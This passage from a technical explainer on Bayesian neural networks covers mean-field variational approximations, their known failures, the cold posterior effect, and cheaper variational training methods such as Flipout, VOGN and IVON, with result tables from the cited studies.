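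| Network and training data | Accuracy, sampling | Accuracy, one pass | AUROC, sampling | AUROC, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 98.70% | 98.54% | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| ResNet-18, digits | 99.37% | 99.30% | 0.994 | 0.940 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.52% | 91.20% | 0.892 | 0.959 |
| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 81.49% | 63.86% | 0.862 | 0.783 |

The one-pass network loses little accuracy on the easier tasks. But it made almost twice as many errors on CINIC-10, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but more varied pictures. The better detection on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the rescaling factor, which was chosen according to how well the network detected unfamiliar images.

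Klein and colleagues report that one pass was up to 3,936 times as fast as 30 weight samples. But the sampling ran in Pyro, a general Python library, while a compiler had tuned the one-pass version for the processor. Multiplying the time of their compiled ordinary network by 30 gives a fairer, if slightly generous, estimate of what sampling could achieve, since it leaves out the drawing of weights. The times below are for the Cortex-A72:

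| Network and batch | 30 samples in Pyro | 30 compiled ordinary passes | One pass with variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 image | 598 ms | 2.8 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Fully connected, 100 images | 775 ms | 34 ms | 5.2 ms |
| ResNet-18, 1 image | 29.1 s | 1.05 s | 0.76 s |
| ResNet-18, 100 images | 155 s | 105 s | 69 s |

By this estimate, most of the reported speedup comes from the software. The method itself is about 19 times as fast for a single image in the small network, and only about 1.4 times as fast in ResNet-18.

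### Removing weights with a low signal-to-noise ratio

The learned standard deviations can also show which weights a network could do without. A weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 has a signal-to-noise ratio |μ|/σ of 5 and almost always keeps its sign. One with μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1 has a ratio of 0.1 and is mostly noise. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights of a trained MNIST network by this ratio and set the lowest ones permanently to zero:

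| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 million | 1.24% |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.24% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% |

Removing 95% of the weights led to five more errors on 10,000 digits, and removing 98% led to 15 more. The 95% cut leaves 120,000 weights, each with a mean and a standard deviation. The network therefore stores 240,000 numbers, a tenth of what an ordinary network of the original size would need, although it must also record where the remaining weights belong. Removing weights takes no further training, unlike distillation. In 2011 Graves could remove at most 11% of the weights from a much smaller network while keeping good performance. Blundell and colleagues credit part of the difference to their mixture prior, which spreads the weights widely.

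Pruning saves time only if the software or hardware skips the zeros. The table gives only error rates, so it doesn't show how pruning affects the uncertainty estimates. Pruning removes the weights that are most uncertain relative to their size. Since a removed weight no longer varies between samples, the sampled networks could agree too much.

### Hardware that makes random weights

Other researchers have kept the sampling and tried to make it cheaper. Cai, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *VIBNN*, built a Bayesian digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired for a particular task. One of their two random number generators counts the ones in a string of random bits, as the training accelerator of Wan and colleagues does. The other combines existing Gaussian numbers into new ones. Both reached the same speed, but the bit-counting version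 used less energy:

| Hardware | Images per second | Images per joule |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA with bit counting | 321,543 | 52,695 |
| Nvidia GTX 1070 GPU | 27,988 | 187 |
| Intel i7-6700k processor | 10,478 | 115 |

Accuracy fell slightly, from 98.10% in software to 97.81%, because the chip used 8-bit numbers. The 283-fold energy advantage over the GPU is probably too high. Dividing images per second by images per joule gives 150 watts for the GPU and 91 watts for the processor, which are their rated maximums. Such a small network is unlikely to draw that much power. The figures also appear to be based on one weight sample per image, because the chip's clock speed leaves no time for a second sample. Averaging over 20 samples would then reduce the throughput to about 16,000 images per second.

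*All-Spin Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Malhotra and colleagues, 2019) simulated a design that gets its randomness from heat. A current pushes a tiny magnet into an unstable position, and thermal noise then tips it into one of two stable states, which gives a random bit. The sum of a few numbers made of these bits is approximately Gaussian.

The same design stores weights in a grid of magnetic devices that multiplies and adds inside the memory. This normally requires fixed weights, and sampling changes them at every pass. Yang and colleagues solved the problem by rearranging the calculation:

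Σ x(μ + σε) = Σ xμ + Σ (xε)σ

One grid holds the means and another the standard deviations, and the hardware multiplies the noise into the inputs instead of the weights. One classification with a single weight sample took 790 nanojoules, 24 times less than on Cai and colleagues' FPGA. The two networks were the same size, but the custom design was only simulated, while the FPGA was a working general-purpose chip, and FPGAs usually need more energy than custom circuits. Random number generation still took 57% of the custom design's energy. Klein describes a photonic prototype in which fluctuations in chaotic light supply the noise.

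Crols, Paim and colleagues (2024), in *TreeGRNG*, reduced the resources the generator itself needs. Their circuit builds each number from eight weighted coin flips. The first sets the sign, and each later flip halves the remaining range. The range ends at four standard deviations on each side of zero, so the second flip places a negative value below −2 with a probability of about 4.5%. For each flip, the circuit compares a uniform random number with a fixed threshold, and it needs no multipliers, adders or lookup tables.

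The newer generator produced 3.7 times as many random numbers per unit of energy as TI-HT, an earlier generator that Crols and colleagues rebuilt with the same 45-nanometre components, and 5.8 times as many per second per unit of area. They did not measure a complete network. If random numbers took 57% of the energy, as in the spin design, replacing the generator with one 3.7 times as efficient would reduce the energy of a prediction by about 41%.

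## What independent Gaussian weights get wrong

Whether Bayes by Backprop's extra computation produces good uncertainty estimates depends on how closely independent Gaussians can match the posterior. Critics have proved that this approximation fails in some simple settings and have measured failures in others. Defenders argue that deep networks partly compensate for its limitations.

### Too narrow for the weights, too wide for familiar inputs

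Suppose the exact posterior of two weights is a Gaussian with mean zero, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Its density forms a narrow diagonal ridge. An independent q cannot tilt to follow the ridge, and KL[q‖p] grows quickly if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none. The best q is therefore small enough to fit inside the ridge. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the posterior, the fitted variance of weight i is

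dᵢ = 1 / (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

This is the variance one weight would have if the other were known exactly. The fitted standard deviation is 0.44, and the true one is 1. Minimising KL[p‖q] instead would give the correct variance for each weight, but it requires averaging over the unknown posterior.

For predictions, the error can go either way. If the model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its variance depends on the input:

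| Input (x₁, x₂) | Exact variance | Variance under q | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.9 |

The two ratios average exactly 1. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proved that this holds for linear regression with any number of weights, when the ratios are averaged over the principal directions of the posterior. So if the variance is too small in one direction, it must be too large in another.

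If the prior is equally wide in all directions, the posterior is narrowest in the direction where the training inputs vary most. In the example, the training inputs must therefore have looked like (1, −1), where q gives too much variance. Odgers and colleagues proved that the mean-field variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact variance. The approximation tends to be underconfident about familiar inputs and overconfident about unfamiliar ones.

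The excess can be large when there are many weights. Suppose all training inputs lie on one diagonal line, the prior variance is 1, and the data reduce the variance along that line to 0.01. For an input of length 1 on the line, q gives a variance of 0.02 with two weights and 0.91 with 1,024, which is close to the prior variance.

These theorems are about linear models. As a first check on neural networks, Odgers and colleagues used the variational optimiser IVON to fit two networks to the same curve. The network with 512 units per layer had much wider uncertainty ranges around the data than the one with 16.

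### One peak among many

The posterior of a network has many peaks, or modes. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights gives a different point in weight space but the same function, so a layer of 1,200 units has 1,200! equivalent orderings. If these orderings gave well-separated modes and q matched one of them perfectly, the KL divergence to the full posterior would still be log(1,200!), or about 7,300 nats, even though q's predictions would exactly match the full posterior's.

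Predictions do change when an approximation misses modes that represent different functions. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample from the posterior of an image classifier, with far more computation than any practical method would use. In two-dimensional slices through the samples, the high-probability region had a complicated shape with several apparent peaks. A single Gaussian can cover only part of such a region, so networks sampled from it may agree with each other more than networks sampled from the posterior would.

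### Units that training switches off

The KL term can also lead a network to use only some of its hidden units. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a network with one layer of 50 tanh units to predict Boston house prices from 13 inputs. After training, 39 of the units had an output weight of almost exactly zero, with a tiny standard deviation, and their incoming weights had returned to the prior.

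A rough calculation shows why. With a standard Gaussian prior, a hidden unit's output weight has a KL divergence of 4.1 nats if μ = 0 and σ = 0.01. The unit then no longer affects the output, so its 13 incoming weights can match the prior and add no KL divergence. If the unit were in use, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 for all 14 weights, the total would be 27 nats. Using the unit therefore improves the training objective only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 23 nats.

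With little data, the network should be very uncertain about most output weights instead of confident that they are zero. To rule out a bad starting point as the cause of this confidence, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network with known weights and started training at those weights. Training still switched off many units, but fewer when there was more data.

The effect on predictions is less clear. If all weights have noise of the same fixed size, training cannot switch units off in this way, because the variance cannot shrink. Fixed noise gave a better test likelihood than learned variances on four of six small data sets, but only one of these gaps was clearly larger than the standard errors. Gaussians with correlations within each layer did worse than independent ones on all six, though only barely on one. This may be because they were harder to train, since Trippe and Turner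 could not use the same noise-reducing technique for them.

Trippe and Turner call this over-pruning and suspect it also explains why Blundell and colleagues could remove most of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But the mixture prior in that network favours weights near zero, so part of the pruning may come from the prior rather than a poor approximation.

### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

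If a network has seen data on the left and on the right, it should be less certain in the middle. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that some mean-field networks cannot represent this. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, one output f and independent Gaussian weights. Let a and b be two inputs and c a point on the straight line between them. Then

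Var[f(c)] ≤ Var[f(a)] + Var[f(b)]

if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The line passes through the origin, and c is closer to the origin than both a and b.
- The line crosses a plane on which one input is zero at a right angle, and c is closer to that plane than both a and b.

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.14 at any such point between them. This limit holds for all means and variances, so a better optimiser or prior cannot remove it.

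If the first-layer weights are fixed, the output variance is a sum over the hidden units, each contributing the variance of its output weight times its squared activation. Along a straight line in input space, a squared ReLU activation is zero on one side and curves upwards on the other, so the sum cannot peak in the middle. Correlations between output weights could add negative terms and allow a peak. Foong and colleagues proved a similar limit for the part of the variance that comes from the first layer.

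The exact posterior was then tested for the same limitation on a small data set with two clusters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. So did an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process and so has a formula for its exact posterior. The mean-field network was equally confident in both places.

This can ruin active learning. In a test on ship propulsion data with 14 inputs, each model started with five random examples and then added the example it was most uncertain about, 50 times. The table shows the test errors, where always predicting the average would give about 1:

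| Hidden layers | Infinite width, chosen examples | Infinite width, random examples | Mean-field, chosen examples | Mean-field, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by mean-field uncertainty was much worse than choosing at random. This method never selected examples from the clusters nearest the origin, which lay between the other clusters. The results were less poor with deeper networks, but using their uncertainty still gave no clear benefit.

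### Whether depth makes up for independence

MacKay wrote in 1992 that ignoring correlations between weights was "no good" for Bayesian neural networks, and many researchers have since treated independence as a severe restriction. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argued that the restriction is severe mainly in shallow networks.

In a network with no activation functions, the layers multiply together into a single matrix of effective weights. Suppose a first-layer weight a feeds two outputs through the weights b and c. The effective weights ab and ac both contain a, so they can be correlated even if a, b and c are independent. Farquhar and colleagues proved that three layers of independent weights in such a network are enough to allow correlations between all pairs of effective weights. They extended part of this result to non-linear networks.

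Both sides agree that deeper networks with independent Gaussian weights can represent complex patterns of uncertainty. Foong and colleagues proved that, with two hidden layers and enough units, these networks can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. Farquhar and colleagues proved a stronger result for regression that covers the whole predictive distribution. But these theorems only establish that a good q exists. That q may need very small weight variances, which make the KL term large, so training may settle on a different one.

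Measurements of what training finds give conflicting results. Farquhar and colleagues sampled the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights and fitted Gaussians to single modes. Leaving out correlations between weights made the fit much worse in shallow networks but hardly mattered in deep ones. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) also shows a trained mean-field network with three hidden layers that is less certain between two clusters of data.

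In Foong and colleagues' regression tests, however, mean-field networks were often about ten times too confident between the clusters, and adding layers did not help. Even when training started from a q with the right uncertainty there, optimising the ELBO removed it. These tests are more direct evidence about gaps between data, because they compare predictions and not just weights, and they cover more than a single successful example.

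Small correlations between weights can also have a large combined effect. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear network with one input, one output and M hidden units, whose slope is the sum of M products of two weights. Among the weights that give the right slope β, each weight has mean zero, and the two weights of each unit have a covariance of only β/M. The M covariances add up to the entire slope. Independent weights with the same means would predict a slope of zero on average, so a mean-field q has to fit one mode with non-zero means.

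Farquhar and colleagues compiled results for large image classifiers that showed similar accuracy with and without correlations between weights. But leaving out the correlations roughly doubled the calibration error in two of the three comparisons.

### Very wide networks

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the best mean-field approximation can fail completely as a network gets wider. The theorem applies under these conditions:

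- The network is fully connected and can have any number of layers.
- Its activation function has a limited slope and is odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, as with tanh.
- The weights have a standard Gaussian prior, and the network divides each hidden layer's contribution by the square root of its width M.
- The task is regression with Gaussian noise of fixed size, and the data set stays the same as M grows.

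Under these conditions, the predictions of the best q approach those of the prior, apart from a constant shift if the output has a bias term. The exact posterior still fits the data.

The proof compares q with the prior. The best q must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, which limits its KL divergence from the prior to an amount that does not grow with M. This fixed budget has to cover more and more weights. For one hidden layer and an input x with D components, the average output satisfies

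|E_q[f(x)]| ≤ (2/3) · KL[q‖p(w)] · √((1 + ‖x‖²/D) / M)

If ‖x‖²/D is 1 and the KL divergence is 100 nats, the limit is 3.0 at a width of 1,000 units and 0.09 at a width of a million. For observations of −1 and +1, only the limit of 0.09 rules out a good fit. In an experiment with two such observations, the average output was within about 0.01 of the prior's at a width of 1,000, so the failure can occur at much smaller widths than those at which the theorem guarantees it.

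More data weaken the guarantee. With N observations and L hidden layers, M must be much larger than N^(L+1). For 50,000 observations and one hidden layer, that means well over 2.5 billion units, so the theorem does not rule out the networks people train.

Coker and colleagues proved that with activations that are not odd functions, such as ReLU, there are data sets for which the best q does not return to the prior. In their experiments, though, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit worse. Blundell and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this on MNIST, where the error with a Gaussian prior rose as the layers grew wider.

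### The cold posterior effect

Even a perfect approximation of the posterior may not predict best. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied what happens when one sharpens it with a temperature T:

p_T(w|D) ∝ [ p(D|w) p(w) ]^(1/T)

The ordinary posterior has T = 1, and a "cold" posterior has T below 1. For a Gaussian, the temperature multiplies the variance, so T = 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times smaller. Using T = 0.01 is like counting every observation 100 times and narrowing the prior as well.

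Wenzel and colleagues sampled weights with a Markov chain method that uses minibatches. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, while temperatures below 0.1 predicted much better. Even a temperature of 0.0001 beat SGD. For a classifier of film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

A related trick is to shrink the KL term in variational training. Wenzel and colleagues list papers that multiply it by factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001. Shrinking the term makes the data count more but leaves the prior unchanged.

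If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, T = 1 should predict best on average. If cooling improves predictions, this suggests a problem with at least one of the prior, the likelihood and the computation.

Wenzel and colleagues found little sign of sampling errors. Their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small networks, and cooling helped at every minibatch size.

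The standard Gaussian prior was a suspected cause of the cold posterior effect because a classifier with weights drawn from it tended to put nearly all images into the same few classes. But changing the prior's width did not remove the effect. Priors based on data have not settled the question either. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), they seem to weaken the effect in smaller models, but the effect increases in larger ones.

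The randomly cropped and mirrored copies used to train image classifiers carry some extra information, but the usual likelihood counts each photograph only once. Cooling the posterior may partly correct this undercount. When Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without the copies, the cold posterior effect disappeared, and they concluded that it is "largely an artifact" of data augmentation. However, *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* cites work in which the effect persisted even with a likelihood designed to account for the copies.

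Izmailov and colleagues produced the best available reference for the exact posterior by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors. They drew 720 weight samples for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which took more computation than 60 million epochs of SGD. At T = 1, without augmentation, the samples gave more accurate predictions than SGD or an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. The mean-field predictions were further from the Monte Carlo predictions than the ensemble's were.

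T = 1 was also the best temperature on film reviews, unlike in the 2020 study. Data augmentation cannot explain this difference, because the 2020 study did not use it for text. But the prior variance was 1 in 2020 and 1/40 in 2021, so the two studies were sampling different posteriors.

The reference is imperfect because some weights had clearly different distributions in separate chains, although the chains gave similar predictions for most images. On heavily corrupted images, even a single SGD network predicted better than the reference. Cooling reduced this problem. A good approximation of the posterior therefore does not guarantee good predictions when the inputs change.

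The type of prior mattered little in the 2021 study. On film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior and 86.3% with a mixture of Gaussians. On MNIST, by contrast, a mixture prior had clearly improved the accuracy of Bayes by Backprop. The results may differ because the mixture mainly offset a weakness of the mean-field approximation, although the tasks and networks also differed.

### Cooling a mean-field approximation

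Cooling has an additional benefit for mean-field methods. Since q gives too much variance near the training data, reducing that variance brings the predictions closer to the exact ones. Odgers and colleagues found this effect in linear regression even with the correct prior and likelihood and no augmentation. It cannot explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who did not use a mean-field approximation.

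*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximation methods, including the mean-field methods Bayes by Backprop and IVON, on three image data sets without data augmentation. It tested four types of prior at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The type of prior made almost no difference. Lowering the temperature helped both mean-field methods substantially but had less effect on methods that train several networks and push them apart. Even at their best temperatures, the mean-field methods had the weakest results overall.

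The study fixed the width of each prior, tried only a few training settings and chose among them by accuracy, which may have hurt calibration. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation method first and then tuning the temperature on validation data.

Tuning the temperature on validation data that resemble the training data can make a mean-field network even more overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. In regression tests by Odgers and colleagues, the best temperature was below 1 for familiar inputs but often above 1 for unfamiliar ones, where q already had too little variance.

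## Ways to learn weight uncertainty with less noise and overhead

Bayes by Backprop struggles with larger networks partly because it uses independent Gaussians, but also because its gradients are noisy and it has to learn a second parameter for every weight. Changing how the random weights are drawn reduces the noise. Other methods avoid learning the second parameter by computing σ from averages much like those Adam already keeps.

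### Why larger minibatches do not remove the noise

In ordinary training, averaging the gradient over M examples divides its variance by M. In Bayes by Backprop, all the examples in a minibatch usually share one weight sample. If the noise makes a weight too large, it is too large for every example, so their gradients err in similar ways. The variance of the averaged gradient is then

Var = V/M + (1 − 1/M) C

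where V is the variance of the gradient from a single example and C is the covariance between the gradients from two examples in the same minibatch. Only the first term shrinks as the minibatch grows. With V = 1 and C = 0.002, the variance is 0.012 for 100 examples, 0.003 for 1,000 and 0.0021 for 10,000. With independent noise for each example, it would fall to 0.0001.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) pointed out in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* that the covariance between examples can dominate the gradient variance even in moderately large minibatches. In *Flipout*, Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When all the examples in a minibatch shared the same weight noise, the gradient variance stopped falling at minibatch sizes between 100 and 1,000.

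### Sampling a layer's outputs instead of its weights

Drawing separate weights for every example would remove the covariance but take far too much computation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need 128 million random numbers for a minibatch of 128. Separate weights would also replace one large matrix product, which processors handle efficiently, with 128 small ones.

The local reparameterisation trick of Kingma and colleagues relies on the fact that the weights affect the loss only through each unit's weighted sum. If the weights are independent Gaussians and the inputs x are known, this sum is also Gaussian, with

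mean = Σ μx

variance = Σ σ²x²

The program computes the sum's mean and variance, then draws the sum directly as mean + √variance · ζ, with a new standard Gaussian number ζ for every unit and every example. The layer described above needs only 128,000 random numbers, fewer than the million in a single shared weight sample. The one-pass prediction method of Klein and colleagues starts from similar formulas but has to approximate the distribution of each layer's outputs. Sampling avoids this approximation because each layer draws actual values and passes them on.

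The trick also makes the gradient for σ less noisy. When a program draws weights, a thousand noise values enter each sum, and it is hard to tell how any one of them affected the loss. With the trick, only one noise value enters each sum. Kingma and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient in the top layer of a digit classifier, using minibatches of 1,000 and weight noise proportional to the size of each weight:

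| How the noise is drawn | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One weight sample per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
| Separate weights for each example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 |
| No weight noise | 2,800 | 59 |

The trick reduced the variance by a factor of 6 early in training and 3.6 later, compared with sharing one weight sample across examples. But after 100 epochs, the variance was still 20 times as high as without weight noise. An epoch took 7.4 seconds with the trick, compared with 1,635 seconds when sampling separate weights for each example. That 200-fold speedup isn't a good measure of practical savings, because most programs share one weight sample.

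The price is a second matrix product in each layer, of x² and σ², which roughly doubles the computation in the forward pass. The trick also has several limits:

- A convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions, so its outputs are correlated. Drawing them independently gives biased gradients. Recurrent networks, which reuse their weights at every time step, have the same problem.
- The program never draws individual weights, so it needs a formula for the KL term or a separate weight sample to estimate it. The mixture prior of Blundell and colleagues has no such formula.

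### Random signs for other kinds of layer

Flipout works for convolutional and recurrent layers too. It draws one set of weight noise for the whole minibatch and then flips signs at random for each example. For the weight from input i to output j, with noise Δᵢⱼ, an example uses

Δᵢⱼ sᵢ rⱼ

where every sᵢ and rⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights therefore needs only 2,000 random signs per example. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so flipping its sign does not change its distribution. Each example still sees correctly distributed weights, and the gradient remains correct on average.

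The program computes the layer's output without building a separate weight matrix for each example. It multiplies the inputs by the signs s, multiplies the result by the shared noise matrix, and applies the signs r to that product. It then adds the product of the original inputs and the mean weights. This again takes two matrix products, and Wen and colleagues found that a training step took about twice as long as with shared noise.

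Some covariance remains because all the examples share the same noise magnitudes. In the networks tested, it was too small to matter, and the variance kept falling in inverse proportion to minibatch size, up to about 8,000 examples.

In two digit classifiers trained using Bayes by Backprop with minibatches of 8,192, Flipout needed about a third as many steps as shared noise. Each step took more computation, so training was about 1.5 times as fast overall. In the fully connected classifier, Flipout did about as well as local reparameterisation. With minibatches of around 100, the gain would probably be too small to justify the extra computation, because shared noise adds little variance at that size.

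### Reading the spread from the curvature

Local reparameterisation and Flipout still learn σ by gradient descent. Natural-gradient methods instead keep a running estimate of the curvature of the data loss, c, and compute σ from the relationship that holds at the optimum, 1/σ² = 1/s² + c, where s is the standard deviation of the prior.

A natural gradient accounts for how much a step changes the distribution q. Moving a mean by d, with σ fixed, gives a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²) between the old and new Gaussians. A step of 0.01 barely changes q if σ is 1, but changes it a lot if σ is 0.001. The natural gradient for the mean is the ordinary gradient multiplied by σ², so weights with less uncertainty take smaller steps. Dividing by the curvature has the same effect, and the resulting update is much like Adam's.

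*Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* (2018) compares two ways to estimate the curvature from gradients. VOGN squares the gradient of each example and averages the squares. Vadam averages the gradients first and then squares the result, as Adam does. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, VOGN's estimate is 1 and Vadam's is 0. Averaging cancels more of the gradients in larger minibatches, so Vadam underestimates the curvature and makes σ too large. On a data set of 690 examples, the two methods performed similarly with a minibatch of one, but Vadam got worse as the minibatch grew.

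VOGN's estimate is better but takes more computation, because it needs the gradient for each example and standard software returns only the average over a minibatch. Storing every gradient would take 51 GB for 100 million weights and 128 examples. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, avoided storing them all, but VOGN still took two to five times as long as Adam in most of their tests.

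They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a data set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using 128 GPUs:

| Optimiser | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 66.39% | 1.44 | 0.064 | 44 s |
| SGD | 67.79% | 1.38 | 0.067 | 44 s |
| VOGN | 67.38% | 1.37 | 0.029 | 76 s |

VOGN had less than half the calibration error of the other two at similar accuracy. Osawa and colleagues counted every photograph five times to allow for randomly cropped and mirrored copies, and this makes q narrower. The narrower q resembles the cold posteriors that Wenzel and colleagues studied, so the result does not show how well the ordinary posterior predicts.

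In the tests reported in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Bayes by Backprop did much worse than VOGN. With LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, it reached 64.6% accuracy after 800 epochs, while VOGN reached 67.3% after 210. The larger networks could not be trained with it. However, VOGN averaged over more weight samples per step, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

### IVON line by line

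IVON, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the curvature without separate gradients for each example. Near the mean, the gradient of the average loss is approximately a + k(w − μ), where k is the curvature. Since w − μ = σε, multiplying the gradient by ε/σ gives

aε/σ + kε²

The average of ε is 0 and the average of ε² is 1, so the average of this expression is k. The optimiser already has the gradient and the noise, so the estimate takes only a few more operations per weight.

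The table shows one IVON step for the model used earlier, with a single weight, a standard Gaussian prior and one observation, y = 2. Training again starts at μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.313, with ε = 1. In the formulas, h is the running curvature estimate, λ is the effective number of examples and δ is the weight decay. Here, h starts at 9.19 to match σ. The values of λ, δ and the learning rate α are all 1, and β₁ and β₂ are 0.9.

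| Line | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the weight | w = μ + σε | 0.813 |
| Compute the gradient | ĝ = gradient of the average loss at w | −1.187 |
| Estimate the curvature | ĥ = ĝε/σ | −3.79 |
| Update the average gradient | g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ | −0.119 |
| Update the average curvature | h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ) | 7.98 |
| Correct for starting g at zero | ḡ = g/(1 − β₁ᵗ), where t is the step number | −1.187 |
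| Move the mean | μ ← μ − α(ḡ + δμ)/(h + δ) | 0.577 |
| Compute the new spread | σ ← 1/√(λ(h + δ)) | 0.334 |

The mean moves towards its correct value of 1 and the standard deviation towards 0.707. The last line is the formula for the optimal spread again, where λh is the curvature of the total data loss and 1/(λδ) is the variance of the prior. In Shen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, this prior has a standard deviation of about 0.125.

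A single curvature estimate is very noisy. In the example, the true curvature is 1, but ε = 1 gives an estimate of −3.79 and ε = −1 gives 5.79. σ can't be computed if h + δ is negative, so the update for h includes an extra squared term. With this term, h + δ never falls by more than half in one step, so it stays positive.

Because of the noise, h must also average over many steps. Shen and colleagues set β₂ to 0.99999 for GPT-2, so h averages over roughly the last 100,000 steps. Training lasted 100,000 steps in total, so the starting value h₀ still had a weight of about 37% in the final h, and the learned spread partly reflects that initial guess.

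### How close the cost is to Adam's

Between steps, IVON stores three numbers per weight (μ, g and h), as does Adam (the weight and two running averages). For the 100-million-weight network in the earlier memory example, Adam needs 1.6 GB, including gradients but not activations. IVON needs at least 2.0 GB because it must hold the drawn weights as well as their means, and Bayes by Backprop with Adam needs 4.0 GB.

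Shen and colleagues describe IVON's cost as "nearly identical" to Adam's. This holds for their small image classifier but less well for language models:

| Network | Time, AdamW | Time, IVON | Memory, AdamW | Memory, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.38 h | 0.38 h | 1.7 GB | 1.7 GB |
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | 15.0 h | 18.5 h | 21.8 GB | 23.2 GB |
| GPT-2, 355 million parameters | 37.5 h | 44.7 h | 23.7 GB | 27.7 GB |

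On the two language models, IVON took 23% and 19% longer than AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. It also used about 11 more bytes of memory per weight, or nearly three 32-bit numbers, although the algorithm should need only one. This fits Shen and colleagues' suggestion that their software was not fully optimised. VOGN took 0.68 hours on the ResNet-20, so IVON removed most of the overhead of earlier natural-gradient methods.

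### Results on GPT-2 and ImageNet

Shen and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models from scratch on 49 billion tokens of web text and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

| Parameters | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
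| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

For the largest model, IVON's gain over AdamW is about 0.03 nats per token. Both optimisers ran for the same number of steps, so AdamW had less computing time. The settings for AdamW came from earlier work, while those for IVON came from a search on a smaller model. The results show that variational training can match AdamW at this scale, but not that IVON would do better with equal computing time and tuning.

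On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gave these results, with IVON's predictions averaged over 64 weight samples:

| Optimiser | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.16% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.63% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON | 77.46% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

SGD is a fairer comparison for IVON than AdamW, which did poorly on all the image tasks. On smaller data sets AdamW overfitted badly, with 47% accuracy for a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, compared with 61% for SGD and 63% for IVON. On ImageNet, IVON's accuracy was 0.8 points higher than SGD's, which varied by about 0.45 points between runs. IVON's improvement in calibration is clearer. But with the small ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, SGD was slightly more accurate and better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.020 compared with 0.060 for IVON.

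The evidence from fine-tuning is weaker. On eight language tasks, the 440-million-parameter model DeBERTaV3 averaged 91.1 with IVON and 90.7 with AdamW. But DeBERTaV3's developers had reported AdamW scores that average 91.4, which Shen and colleagues could not reproduce.

### Settings and batch normalisation

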